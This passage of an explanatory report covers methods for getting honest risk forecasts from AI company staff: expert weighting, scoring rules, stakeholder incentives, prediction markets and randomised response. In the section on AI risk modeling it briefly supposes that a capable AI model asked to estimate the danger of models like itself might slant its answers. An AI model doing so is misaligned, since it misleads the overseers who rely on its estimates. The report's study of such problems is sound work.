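D = 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.311

For B:

D = 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.105

The calibration score, where higher is better, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With N seed questions, it is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × D. The value of 2 × N × D is about 6.2 for A and 2.1 for B, so their calibration scores are about 0.10 and 0.55.

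An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also rewards narrow ones. The analyst sets a background range for each question, a little wider than all the experts' answers and the truth together. If r is the share of that background range that each of an expert's four ranges covers, her information score on the question is:

Information = Σ p × ln(p ÷ r)

Suppose we rescale every background range to run from 0 to 100, and A's three numbers are then typically 40, 50 and 60, while B's are 30, 50 and 70. A's numbers split the range into shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so her information score is about 1.15. B's score is about 0.55.

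An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her average information score:

| | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 28% |
| Expert B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 72% |

Suppose A gives a 2 per cent chance that a model will complete at least 18 of the 20 research tasks, and B gives a 20 per cent chance. The weighted answer is 0.28 × 2 + 0.72 × 20 ≈ 15 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for a simple average. Cooke's method also lets the analyst set a minimum calibration score. If that minimum were above 0.10, A would get no weight and the answer would be 20 per cent.

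With only ten seed questions, these weights are fragile. If one of the true values that fell below A's 5 per cent point had been slightly higher and landed in the next range up, her calibration score would have risen to about 0.31 and her share of the weight from 28 to 54 per cent. A perfectly calibrated expert would get A's original score or a lower one about one time in ten. The chi-squared formula is also only approximate with so few questions.

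### Do the weights work?

Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies in a database at Delft as evidence that weighting experts by their performance can improve group judgements. Choosing a fair test is difficult, because the weights have an obvious advantage if analysts judge the result on the same seed questions they used to set the weights.

Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He tested the weights on questions not used to set them and found no clear advantage over simple averaging. Abigail Colson and Cooke replied in 2017 with data from 33 newer studies. They repeatedly set the weights with 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combinations scored higher than equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information.

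For that measure, Colson and Cooke multiplied calibration by informativeness, which hides a trade-off between the two. On the questions left out, the weighted groups had worse calibration scores than the equally weighted ones but came out ahead because their answers were much more informative. A business planning its budget may accept being wrong slightly more often in exchange for narrower forecasts, but a team trying to rule out a catastrophe probably should not, since its worst mistake is to leave the true value outside its range.

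Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe have argued for weighting experts equally, partly because they doubt that seed questions resemble the questions that matter. An expert on volcanoes can practise on past eruptions, but AI developers have no past case of a model replacing a company's entire research staff to practise on.

For an AI company, equal weights seem the better default until it has scored its staff on far more than ten questions. Before then, seed questions could still show that the whole group's ranges are too narrow.

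### How researchers have used these methods on AI risk

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at the research organisation SaferAI, uses IDEA to estimate how much harm attackers could cause with AI. It divides the harm from cyberattacks into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model of a stated ability.

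One method describes a model's ability by naming the hardest task in a standard test that the model can solve, meaning that it succeeds more than nine times in ten. A typical question is how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if it has full access to a model that can solve tasks up to that level. This is much clearer than asking about a "highly capable" model, although experts still have to guess what else such a model could do.

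In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. They asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effects on one of these, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, and nine agreed. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to consider up to 50 combinations, in two rounds. Experienced forecasters led a discussion between the rounds.

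Some of the experts handled uncertainty oddly. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should give a wider range, unless they know something the others don't. The researchers scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), and the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the starting figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability.

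The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while a guess about the number of attackers has no upper limit.

The researchers weighted every expert equally. They offered simple calibration exercises as training but did not use seed questions to set weights. They advise against using their exact results for decisions.

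Nine risk models with dozens of factors need far more estimates than experts have time to provide, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as Claude's. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. That could mean they were right, but five copies of the same model would be expected to agree anyway. They sometimes said that a more capable AI would help attackers less, which makes no sense when the more capable AI can do everything the weaker one can.

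These faults affected the results. In two of the nine kinds of attack, the estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 made attacks less harmful. The researchers think this was partly because the simulated experts' answers assumed that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because the answers gave narrower ranges than the original data. If a few very expensive attacks account for much of the expected damage, a range that leaves them out lowers the average.

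Agreement between simulated and human experts can't show that either is right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes another problem, circularity. A model that estimates the danger of models like itself may share their blind spots, and a more capable model might slant its answers. Anthropic already has this problem to some degree when it uses Claude to rate how much of its research Claude leads.

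The paper also discusses who else could answer. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biology. Skilled general forecasters are easier to find and may do as well on some questions, but nobody knows whether they can judge how much a model helps with one technical step of an attack. Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers rely on expert opinion partly because AI tests don't measure the inputs that risk models require, so better tests would reduce that reliance.

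Errors can also build up when a model multiplies many estimates together. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, and experts estimate each chance at 80 per cent. Each estimate is only ten percentage points too low, but the estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds is 11 per cent instead of 35 per cent.

The hardest problem is checking the final figure. Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with past floods, but the catastrophes described by these models of AI risk haven't happened. Murray and colleagues hope to publish advance predictions for experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks. Such experiments could test parts of a model, though not its final figure.

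### Seed questions for AI company staff

AI companies run experiments every day, so they have a better supply of seed questions than most of the organisations that have used Cooke's model. The best ones would closely resemble the judgement the company needs:

| Judgement | Possible seed question |
|---|---|
| Can the model do a junior researcher's job? | How many of the next 20 junior-level tasks will it finish without help? |
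| How much time does it save? | How many minutes will a named task take in a timed trial in which AI is allowed? |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | How many of the next 100 attempts by outside testers will get past the filters? |
| Does it stay within its instructions? | In how many of the next 200 long runs will monitors record an unauthorised action? |

Another kind of seed question could test how well staff allow for improvements that nobody has made yet, as the Opus 4.6 survey required respondents to do. The company could show staff an older model's score with ordinary prompting and ask them to estimate its score after specialists had spent two weeks improving its tools. The company would already know the answer and could choose staff who had not seen it.

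Staff should not be able to look up or influence the answers. An engineer who has predicted that a model will finish 12 tasks shouldn't set up its tools.

The seed questions should also cover several models and kinds of test. Cooke's formula treats each seed question as a separate piece of evidence. If all ten concern one model that is unexpectedly strong, an expert who underestimated it could get every question wrong because of that one mistake. A good record on questions about coding tasks is also weak evidence that an expert can judge biological weapons risks.

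Seed questions test people when little depends on the answer. A researcher could predict next month's test scores well and still lower her estimate of a system's risk when a high one would delay a launch. Cooke's weights would then give her extra influence over the decision because of her good record on the seed questions.

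## Rewarding truthful probabilities

A company could discourage staff from skewing their risk estimates by paying them according to how accurate those estimates turn out to be. This can work only if the payment formula is right and staff have little else to gain or lose from the answer.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a company asks an expert how likely outside testers are to break a model's safeguards by 1 March. It gives her a fixed fee and later deducts b dollars times her Brier score. She believes the probability is p but may report a different number, q. If the testers succeed, she loses b(1 − q)², and if they fail, she loses bq². Her expected loss is:

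b × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = b × [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]

Her report affects only (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. The last term, p(1 − p), reflects how uncertain she really is. If b is $1,000 and she believes the probability is 30 per cent, she loses $210 on average if she reports 30 per cent and $250 if she reports 10 per cent.

Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if an honest report always has a better expected score than any other. Some rules that look just as fair are not proper. If the company deducted $1,000 times the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, the same expert would lose $420 on average by honestly saying 30 per cent but only $300 by saying zero.

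Proper rules also reward people for finding things out. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) sets out the general result that a better-informed forecaster can expect a better score. Suppose the expert could spend an afternoon attacking the safeguards herself, after which her probability would be either 10 per cent or 50 per cent, with equal chances of each. Her expected loss would fall from $210 to $170, so the afternoon would be worth $40 to her.

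All this assumes that she values every dollar equally, a condition that *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) states. Someone who dislikes large losses may give an answer closer to 50 per cent than she believes, because an answer of 50 per cent costs $250 whatever happens. The company can avoid this by paying in raffle tickets, since each ticket adds the same amount to her chance of winning a prize.

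### What an outside stake does to the answer

Now suppose that a high estimate makes a delay more likely, and that the expert would lose by a delay because she owns shares or wants to please her manager. She loses s dollars times q on top of the forecasting penalty:

Expected loss = b × [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] + s × q

Raising q slightly changes this total at a rate of 2b(q − p) + s. At her best report the rate is zero, so:

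q = p − s ÷ (2b)

If p is 0.30, b is $1,000 and s is $400, she reports 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10:

| Report | Expected forecasting loss | Loss from likely delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $210 | $120 | $330 |
| 20% | $220 | $80 | $300 |
| 10% | $250 | $40 | $290 |
| 0% | $300 | $0 | $300 |

Everyone with this stake gives an answer 20 percentage points below the chance they believe, or zero if they believe it is less than 20 per cent. A company that knew the stake could add the 20 points back, but it could not recover beliefs below 20 per cent, because everyone who held one would answer zero.

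To keep the distortion to one percentage point, b has to be 50 times s, which can make b impractically large. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares and thinks the share price would be 1 per cent lower if she reported certain danger than if she reported none. Her s is $20,000, so the company would need a b of $1 million for a single question. With a b of $100, which is closer to the forecasting prizes companies have offered, she would report zero even if she were almost sure of the danger.

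Averaging helps more than a bigger prize does. If the company averages 20 people's answers, each person's report moves the result by only a twentieth as much, so s falls to a twentieth of its value. The distortion in the example shrinks from 20 points to one. This works for a stake that depends on the company's final decision, but it doesn't help a junior researcher who worries that her manager will see her answer.

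Companies also tend to act on thresholds, which can make a modest stake far more damaging. Suppose the company delays a release if the expert says 20 per cent or more, and a delay would cost her $400. If she believes 25 per cent, saying 19.9 instead adds less than $3 to her expected forecasting loss, because the Brier penalty for small lies is very small. She gains by saying just under 20 per cent even if she believes the probability is as high as about 83 per cent.

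### Cancelling the stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, works out what a decision maker would have to pay an expert with a stake in the decision to forecast honestly. In his example, a mayor asks for a weather forecast before choosing between the town park and a private banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so she would like to predict rain. Boutilier proves that an honest forecast is her best choice only if the mayor pays her an ordinary proper score minus whatever she gains from the mayor's decision.

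In the AI example, the company would have to pay the expert $400 times q, which exactly replaces what she expects to lose. She would get $120 for saying 30 per cent and $360 for saying 90. The same payment would be a bribe to report danger if it went to a colleague with no shares. He would raise his answer by 20 points for the same reason that she used to lower hers. The company therefore has to know each person's stake.

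The company will know the stakes only roughly. Boutilier shows that if it can place each stake within a range of δ dollars, and always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle, then nobody can gain more than δ by lying. Under the quadratic rule, a lie of size d costs b × d², so the largest lie worth telling is the square root of δ ÷ b. With δ at $50 and b at $1,000, someone trying to get across a threshold could still gain by misstating their probability by up to about 22 percentage points. Boutilier is somewhat reassured that the temptation is greatest near the threshold, where the decision maker is almost indifferent between the options. But a 22-point lie can hide a probability of catastrophe that is far from the threshold, so this is not reassuring here.

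Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for forecasters to know which false forecast would benefit them, but Boutilier finds that they are still tempted to lie, and AI companies publish many of their thresholds anyway. His more practical advice is to ask people whose interests match the decision maker's, or who have little stake in the decision. Employers can also require forecasts from staff who expect to lose by giving them. All of this assumes that the decision maker wants the truth, and a company hoping to hear that its model is safe has no reason to pay people to say otherwise.

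### When nobody can check the answer

The Brier score also requires a known outcome, and nobody will ever observe whether a model could have replaced a world-leading weapons specialist in a project that never took place. Economists have devised several ways to score answers to such questions by comparing them with other people's answers.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. Suppose that two engineers examine a model separately. The company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, and that each engineer has an 80 per cent chance of noticing warning signs if the flaw exists and a 20 per cent chance of seeing false ones if it doesn't. An engineer who has seen warning signs should think there is a 68 per cent chance that her colleague has too. If she has seen none, she should put that chance at 32 per cent.

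The company asks each engineer only whether they saw warning signs. It treats a "yes" as a 68 per cent forecast that a colleague will say yes, and a "no" as a 32 per cent forecast of the same thing. It then grades the forecast with the Brier score, where lower is better. If her colleague is honest, an engineer who saw warning signs expects a score of about 0.22 if she says so and 0.35 if she denies it, so she does better by telling the truth.

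But the engineers could score higher, 0.10 each, by agreeing to always say no. They wouldn't even have to discuss it if both knew the company was hoping for a "no". The method also requires the company to know all the probabilities in advance, and it doesn't know them for a new kind of model.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes that last requirement. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The score for an answer is:

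log(actual share giving that answer ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 20 per cent say "yes, the model is dangerous" where the group predicted 10 per cent, everyone who said yes scores log 2, or about 0.69. Those who said no score log(80 ÷ 90), about −0.12. Each person also gets a score for their prediction, which is the sum, over all the answers, of:

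actual share × log(own predicted share ÷ actual share)

This is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

The formula favours answers that are more common than people expected. This encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who answers "yes", the model is dangerous, will usually expect more "yes" answers than someone who thinks it is safe. She therefore expects the group's prediction for "yes" to be too low, and "yes" to score best. Prelec proved that truth is the best reply if everyone else is truthful, the respondents share the same background assumptions, and the group is large. In a group of sixteen, like Anthropic's, one person's answer changes the actual share by six percentage points.

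Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tested the serum in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists. They told one group that truthful answers, as judged by the formula, would increase a donation to charity. In that group 1.7 per cent admitted to having falsified data, compared with 0.6 per cent of those who were not told this. The higher figure is probably nearer the truth, since few people would falsely confess to fraud, but nobody could check. Few of these psychologists had much reason to think their answers would affect their own income, whereas an AI company's staff might.

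Prelec and colleagues later used the same idea to choose between answers. Their method picks the answer that is more popular than the group predicted, even if only a minority gave it. On questions with known answers, it made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. It could help where a few specialists know something that most of their colleagues don't, provided the specialists also know they are in a minority.

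*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a simpler scheme, reciprocal scoring. Organisers pick people with strong forecasting records, divide them at random into teams, and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. The teams get their scores within days, even if the question is about events 25 years away. If each team expects the other to be careful and honest, its best guess at the other's median is its own best guess at the truth.

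According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), people in an experiment gave significantly more accurate answers under reciprocal scoring than with no score. They were slightly less accurate than people scored against the real outcomes, but the difference could have been chance, and they spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources. The survey also notes that the set-up differed from reciprocal scoring proper, so it is unclear how far the result carries over. A second study showed that the method was practical for a question with an unobservable outcome, but not that it was accurate.

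Karger and colleagues accept that teams could also score well by colluding or by agreeing on an effortless guess, and say organisers must set ground rules to prevent this. They treat such scores as a "silver standard", to be used alongside questions that events will settle.

Reciprocal scoring has a worse problem at an AI company, even without collusion. Suppose an engineer has seen a model do something alarming that nobody else knows about. She now thinks the risk is 30 per cent but expects the other team to say 5, so the method rewards her for saying 5. A safety team most needs to hear from people with evidence that others lack, but reciprocal scoring rewards them for leaving it out of their estimates unless they can share it with everyone first.

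People may also be bad at guessing what their peers think. *Metasurvey* (Grace, 2016) cites a survey in which philosophers predicted one another's views on thirty questions. They got the leading view wrong on four questions, and on three more they expected a close result when there was a large majority.

None of these methods removes the influence of an outside stake, since each assumes people care only about their score. If everyone at a company holds shares and knows that everyone else does, each person can expect low answers from the others. Giving a low answer then improves their score as well as serving their interests as a shareholder.

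### Forecasts that prevent their own test

Another difficulty is that acting on a forecast can make it impossible to check, even if the forecaster has no stake and the outcome would be easy to observe. Suppose a company asks how likely a model is to cause a serious incident within six months of release, and holds the model back if the answer is 20 per cent or more. A high forecast means no release, so nobody learns whether it was right. OpenAI's own forecasts for GPT-6.1 Astra can't be checked for this reason, because the company shelved the model.

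The lack of outcomes for unreleased models also distorts the forecasts. Suppose the company deducts $1,000 times the Brier score after a release and nothing if there is no release. An expert who puts the probability at 15 per cent expects to lose $127.50 by saying so. If she says 21 per cent instead, the company holds the model back and she loses nothing. If the company instead pays a bonus for accuracy after a release, she is tempted to understate the probability. An expert who believes it is 30 per cent will say 19.9 per cent, because she earns no bonus unless the model is released. Both incentives apply even if she doesn't otherwise care whether the model is released.

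With a single expert, the company can fix part of this problem by deducting $160 whenever it holds a model back. That is the amount an honest forecaster at exactly 20 per cent would expect to lose after a release. An expert who believes the probability is 15 per cent now prefers to say so, because she expects to lose only $127.50. An expert who believes it is 30 per cent would expect to lose about $220 by reporting just under 20 per cent, so she prefers the $160 deduction. Both therefore have a reason to report a probability on the correct side of the threshold. But the deduction is the same for every answer above the threshold, so the company still cannot reward anyone for saying 30 per cent rather than 90.

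Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave what Boutilier calls the first explicit formal treatment of forecasts that guide decisions. In their 2010 paper, a decision maker asks how likely each action is to succeed and takes the one with the highest forecast. They showed that the usual symmetrical scoring rules, including the quadratic one, fail to reward honesty in this setting, although a specially designed rule can do so when there is only one expert. If many people trade forecasts in a market, someone can always profit by exaggerating the prospects of an inferior action.

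Yiling Chen and co-authors proved that, in a market, the decision maker can make honesty strictly the best policy only if every action has some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks. The decision maker does this by dividing each score by the probability that the chosen action had of being selected. A company might release one in every hundred of the models that it would otherwise hold back, picked by lottery, and multiply the forecasting penalties for those models by 100. A penalty that applies one time in a hundred but is a hundred times as large has the same expected value as one that always applies, so the forecaster can ignore the lottery and report what she believes.

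A shop can use such a lottery to choose the colour of a button on its website. But if forecasters think a model has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the lottery would itself create a 0.3 per cent chance of one, just to keep the forecasters honest. Making the lottery rarer would require penalties too large to collect. If the company released one such model in a million, the maximum penalty would grow from $1,000 to $1 billion, which no forecaster could pay. The company should also ignore the lottery if it selected a frightening model for release, but if staff suspected that it would, they would lose their incentive to forecast truthfully.

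A forecast can also change the outcome without stopping the release. If an expert puts the risk at 30 per cent and the company then adds safeguards that reduce it to 5 per cent, her record will make her look alarmist. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) studies forecasts that affect what they predict, and adds audits that penalise experts caught misreporting. It assumes that larger lies are easier to catch. An auditor would need evidence of what the expert believed besides her forecast, such as her notes or messages to colleagues.

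It is simpler to score people on results that will arrive whatever the company decides, such as the seed question about how many of 100 attacks get past the filters. The company can commit to that test in advance and run it even if it later shelves the model. If the results come in before the release decision, the forecasts also matter less to that decision, which reduces the outside stake. But the question about real-world harm stays unscored, and someone still has to estimate the real-world danger from 12 successful attacks in a laboratory.

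### Prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch

Several large companies have let employees bet on such results in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 70 cents implies a chance of roughly 70 per cent, and anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied three firms in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. The 2013 working paper identifies the third as Koch Industries, which makes basic materials, but the version published in 2015 calls it Firm X.

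| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | A hand-picked group |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | The company's quarterly goals | Weekly car sales, popularity of new features | The economy, prices, politics |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for a few $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

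The markets beat the in-house experts at all three companies, with squared errors about a quarter lower at Ford and Google and 8 to 9 per cent lower at Koch. Ford is the hardest test, because it employs people to forecast sales and plans production around their forecasts. The Ford result is also the least certain, because the data covered only 78 forecasts and a gap of that size could arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google, the experts were product managers whom the organisers had asked to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges, and they may not have tried very hard.

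Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about their own work. Contracts that paid out if a project finished on time were overpriced by roughly 24 cents on the dollar. The bias was small for demand for Google's products and might have been chance, and the traders were slightly pessimistic about outside news. This is a bad sign for readiness judgements, which are much more like forecasts of project deadlines than forecasts of outside news.

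Some of the optimism may have been strategic, because people working on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet on its success. But strategy does not explain why optimism rose for a day or so when Google's share price did. When the shares rose 2 per cent, prediction market prices for good outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher. New recruits, most of them straight from university, were more optimistic too. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) also found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar bets, so the market had fewer independent opinions than traders.

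The bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period. Experienced and successful traders bet against it and made money, and unsuccessful ones tended to drop out. This correction requires enough well-informed people with no connection to the project. Google opened its market to everyone, but an AI company may let only a few dozen people know what its newest model can do, and most of them will have helped to build it. Koch's 57 traders were well calibrated from the start, but they were betting on things like commodity prices, which had nothing to do with their own performance.

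Ford's staff bet on whether possible new features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level of interest in focus groups. Ford avoided the problem of forecasts that prevent their own test by showing every feature to a focus group, whatever its market price, so every bet had an outcome. Prices were still much too high for features that got a mixed reception from staff. Betting optimistically at Ford always meant buying, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not separate optimism from a preference for buying over selling.

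After about two weeks, Ford changed the rules so that contracts paid out according to the final market price instead of the focus-group results. Traders then had to guess what other traders would think, as in reciprocal scoring but without its safeguards. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not obtain the focus-group results for that period, so nobody outside Ford knows whether accuracy suffered.

### Why managers shut them down

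At Google, a senior executive told a company meeting that his colleagues had failed for six quarters to hire a particular manager, and that the prediction market had been right to doubt they would. He joked that he was outraged by "the lack of brown-nosing at this company". The executives changed their plans and made the hire the next quarter. The market's pessimism was useful because it prompted them to act, but a scoring rule would have marked down anyone who kept betting that they would fail.

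Other managers have closed or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management did this, and one of the projects became a well-known debacle. They suggest that executives may prefer a vaguer measure of a project that is going badly, or may not want the whole workforce to hear about it. There is also a legal reason to restrict a market. If it reveals that a major project is going to fail, it creates inside information, and the company may then have to restrict its employees' share trading or tell investors early. Google kept the goals that mattered most to its share price out of its market. Any AI company with publicly traded shares would face the same difficulty with a market on whether its next model will cross a danger threshold.

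In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), Dan Schwarz describes meeting several of these obstacles when he tried to revive the idea. He built a market at Waymo, the self-driving car company, to forecast safety measures. A vice-president told him that the market would help spread this information between divisions, and that his own division's goal was to restrict it. Schwarz found no manager willing to back the project. At Google, where he launched a second company-wide market in 2020, the managers who planned data centres accepted that it would improve their forecasts, but their own bosses did not judge them on accuracy.

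### Markets inside AI companies

Schwarz's market also hosted a forecasting contest in 2022 on Google's language models. Employees bet on technical milestones and on when Google would put the models into its products. Six months in, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schwarz says that most people close to the technology were much less surprised than management was. A market should close that kind of gap, but the contest's questions were about Google's plans, and executives turned out to need a forecast of what Microsoft and OpenAI would do. He concluded that companies find it much easier to use forecasts about competitors, because no one at the company has to defend the project. Readiness judgements lack that advantage because they are always about the company's own work.

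Anthropic also has a prediction market, which Keri Warr, a member of its technical staff, announced at a conference in 2024 and said had a "focus on decision-makers", according to Schwarz. The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, citing The Information, reports that employees at Google and Anthropic bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. Neither account gives accuracy figures or mentions bets on danger thresholds. If Anthropic's staff are as optimistic about deadlines as Google's were, the market's early prices would need a large correction.

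Public prediction markets give AI developers' employees a new way to profit from release decisions. The Information reported that in December 2025, four accounts on the betting site Polymarket together made more than $13,000 by predicting the week in which OpenAI would release a new model. The timing raised suspicions that insiders were behind the accounts. OpenAI has since banned staff from betting on confidential information and fired someone who did, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). An employee who has bet on a release date has a reason to call the model ready, just as a shareholder does. A company can forbid such bets, but it usually pays its staff in shares, so they still have a shareholder's incentive.

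## Protecting frank answers and bringing in outside reviewers

A company that pays its staff in shares can still make unwelcome answers safer to give by anonymizing them. It can also put the same questions to outsiders, who have no shares or job there to lose.

### Named, confidential and anonymous answers

In a named survey, managers can see who said what. In a confidential survey, a third party, such as an outside firm, knows the names but passes on only the answers. In an anonymous survey, nobody records the names.

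METR reports that Anthropic sent direct messages to the five people whose answers to its survey about Opus 4.6 implied more risk, so the survey was not anonymous. Knowing respondents' names lets organisers ask what a puzzling answer meant and compare each person's forecasts with later results. An outside firm running a confidential survey can still do both, provided that staff trust the firm.

Anonymity can also make people careless. *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three studies with college students. Completely anonymous students sometimes admitted to more embarrassing things, but their reports were consistently less accurate. The researchers suggest that people take less care over their answers when they can't be held accountable for them.

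In a survey of sixteen people, anonymity may protect hardly anyone. Suppose the survey asks for team and seniority, and the respondents come from four teams with two levels of seniority in each. The eight resulting groups average two people, and a manager can identify the answers of anyone who is alone in a group. Written comments reveal even more, because colleagues recognise each other's arguments.

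Leaving out the background questions helps keep respondents anonymous, but it makes their answers harder to interpret. METR wanted Anthropic to describe how much access each respondent had to the model, and in a small company that could identify people. A lone dissenter also knows that her managers will see one alarming answer among sixteen and may try to guess whose it is. If all sixteen give the same answer, everyone's answer is known, even if the survey was anonymous.

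### Using a coin to hide an answer

The economist Stanley Warner proposed a stronger form of protection, randomised response, in 1965. A company using a later version of his method might ask, "Do you think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that this model has crossed the threshold?" Each person tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say "yes" whatever they believe. A manager who sees a "yes" cannot tell whether it is the person's real answer or the result of the coin toss.

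The company can still estimate how many people are worried. About half the group tells the truth and the other half says "yes", so:

Share saying yes = ½ × true share + ½

True share = 2 × share saying yes − 1

If 25 per cent of staff really think the chance is that high, about 62.5 per cent will say "yes". Only 40 per cent of those people hold the view, so a "yes" does not reveal what any one of them thinks.

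The price is a much less precise result. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. If y is the share expected to say "yes" and n is the number of respondents, the standard error of the estimated true share is:

2 × √(y × (1 − y) ÷ n)

With a true share of 25 per cent, y is 0.625:

| Respondents | Standard error, direct question | Standard error, with the coin |
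|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 points | 24 points |
| 80 | 5 points | 11 points |
| 400 | 2 points | 5 points |

With the coin, a company needs five times as many people to get the same precision as without it. With only sixteen people, the estimate is nearly worthless. If a quarter of them were worried, half the group or fewer would still say "yes" in about one survey in five, and the formula would then put the share of worried staff at zero or below.

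The company could instead have people roll a die, say "yes" if they get a six, and answer truthfully otherwise. With sixteen respondents, the standard error would fall to about 15 percentage points. But two-thirds of those who said "yes" would actually be worried, so each of them would have less deniability.

### Does the method make people more candid?

Randomised response reduced false answers in studies but did not eliminate them. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues, 2005) pooled six studies in which researchers already knew the truth about each respondent. On average, 38 per cent of answers were false with randomised response, compared with 49 per cent with other methods.

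In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) checked survey methods against an official election result. They asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion. Direct questions led to a large underestimate of the vote against the measure, while randomised response came much closer to the official result.

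However, *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found that the method could backfire, producing lower estimates than a direct question. Some people said "no" when the coin flip required them to say "yes", because they worried that they would seem to be confessing.

A little of this behaviour can make the estimate much too low. Suppose 400 employees take part and a quarter of them are worried. About 250 should say "yes", including 150 unworried people who do so only because of the coin. If one in five of those 150 refuses, 220 people say "yes" and the formula gives 10 per cent instead of 25. Understating employees' worry in this way would suit a company hoping to release its model.

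Most of this research is about votes and embarrassing behaviour, so nobody knows how well the method would work for judgements about AI. It also gives only a head count. If one engineer in a hundred has seen a model do something alarming, a safety team needs to know what she saw, and it can't learn that from coin-flip answers.

### Giving dissent a place to go

One way to preserve such evidence is to record minority views next to the main conclusion. American intelligence agencies did this in their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Most judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case for this, and the bureau turned out to be right. But the version the government published that month did not name the agencies that disagreed, so the agencies appeared more united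 to the public than they were.

A dissent in an AI company's internal risk report could go missing from its public one in the same way. The company could guard against this by publishing the range of its assessors' estimates and requiring whoever approves a release to answer the strongest objection in writing. The officials who approved Challenger's launch could not have overlooked the engineers' advice if they had had to reply to it.

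People may not think of an objection, or may not want to seem disloyal by raising one. The psychologist Gary Klein suggested a remedy in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before a decision, the team imagines that the project has already failed badly. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, then reads them out in turn. An AI team might imagine that its model caused a serious incident three months after release. Because everyone has been asked to find flaws, raising one takes less courage.

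Klein drew on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. People gave more reasons for an event when told it had definitely happened than when told it might have. The experimenters counted the reasons but did not check whether the reasons were correct. A premortem may therefore produce a longer list of dangers without a better estimate of any of them.

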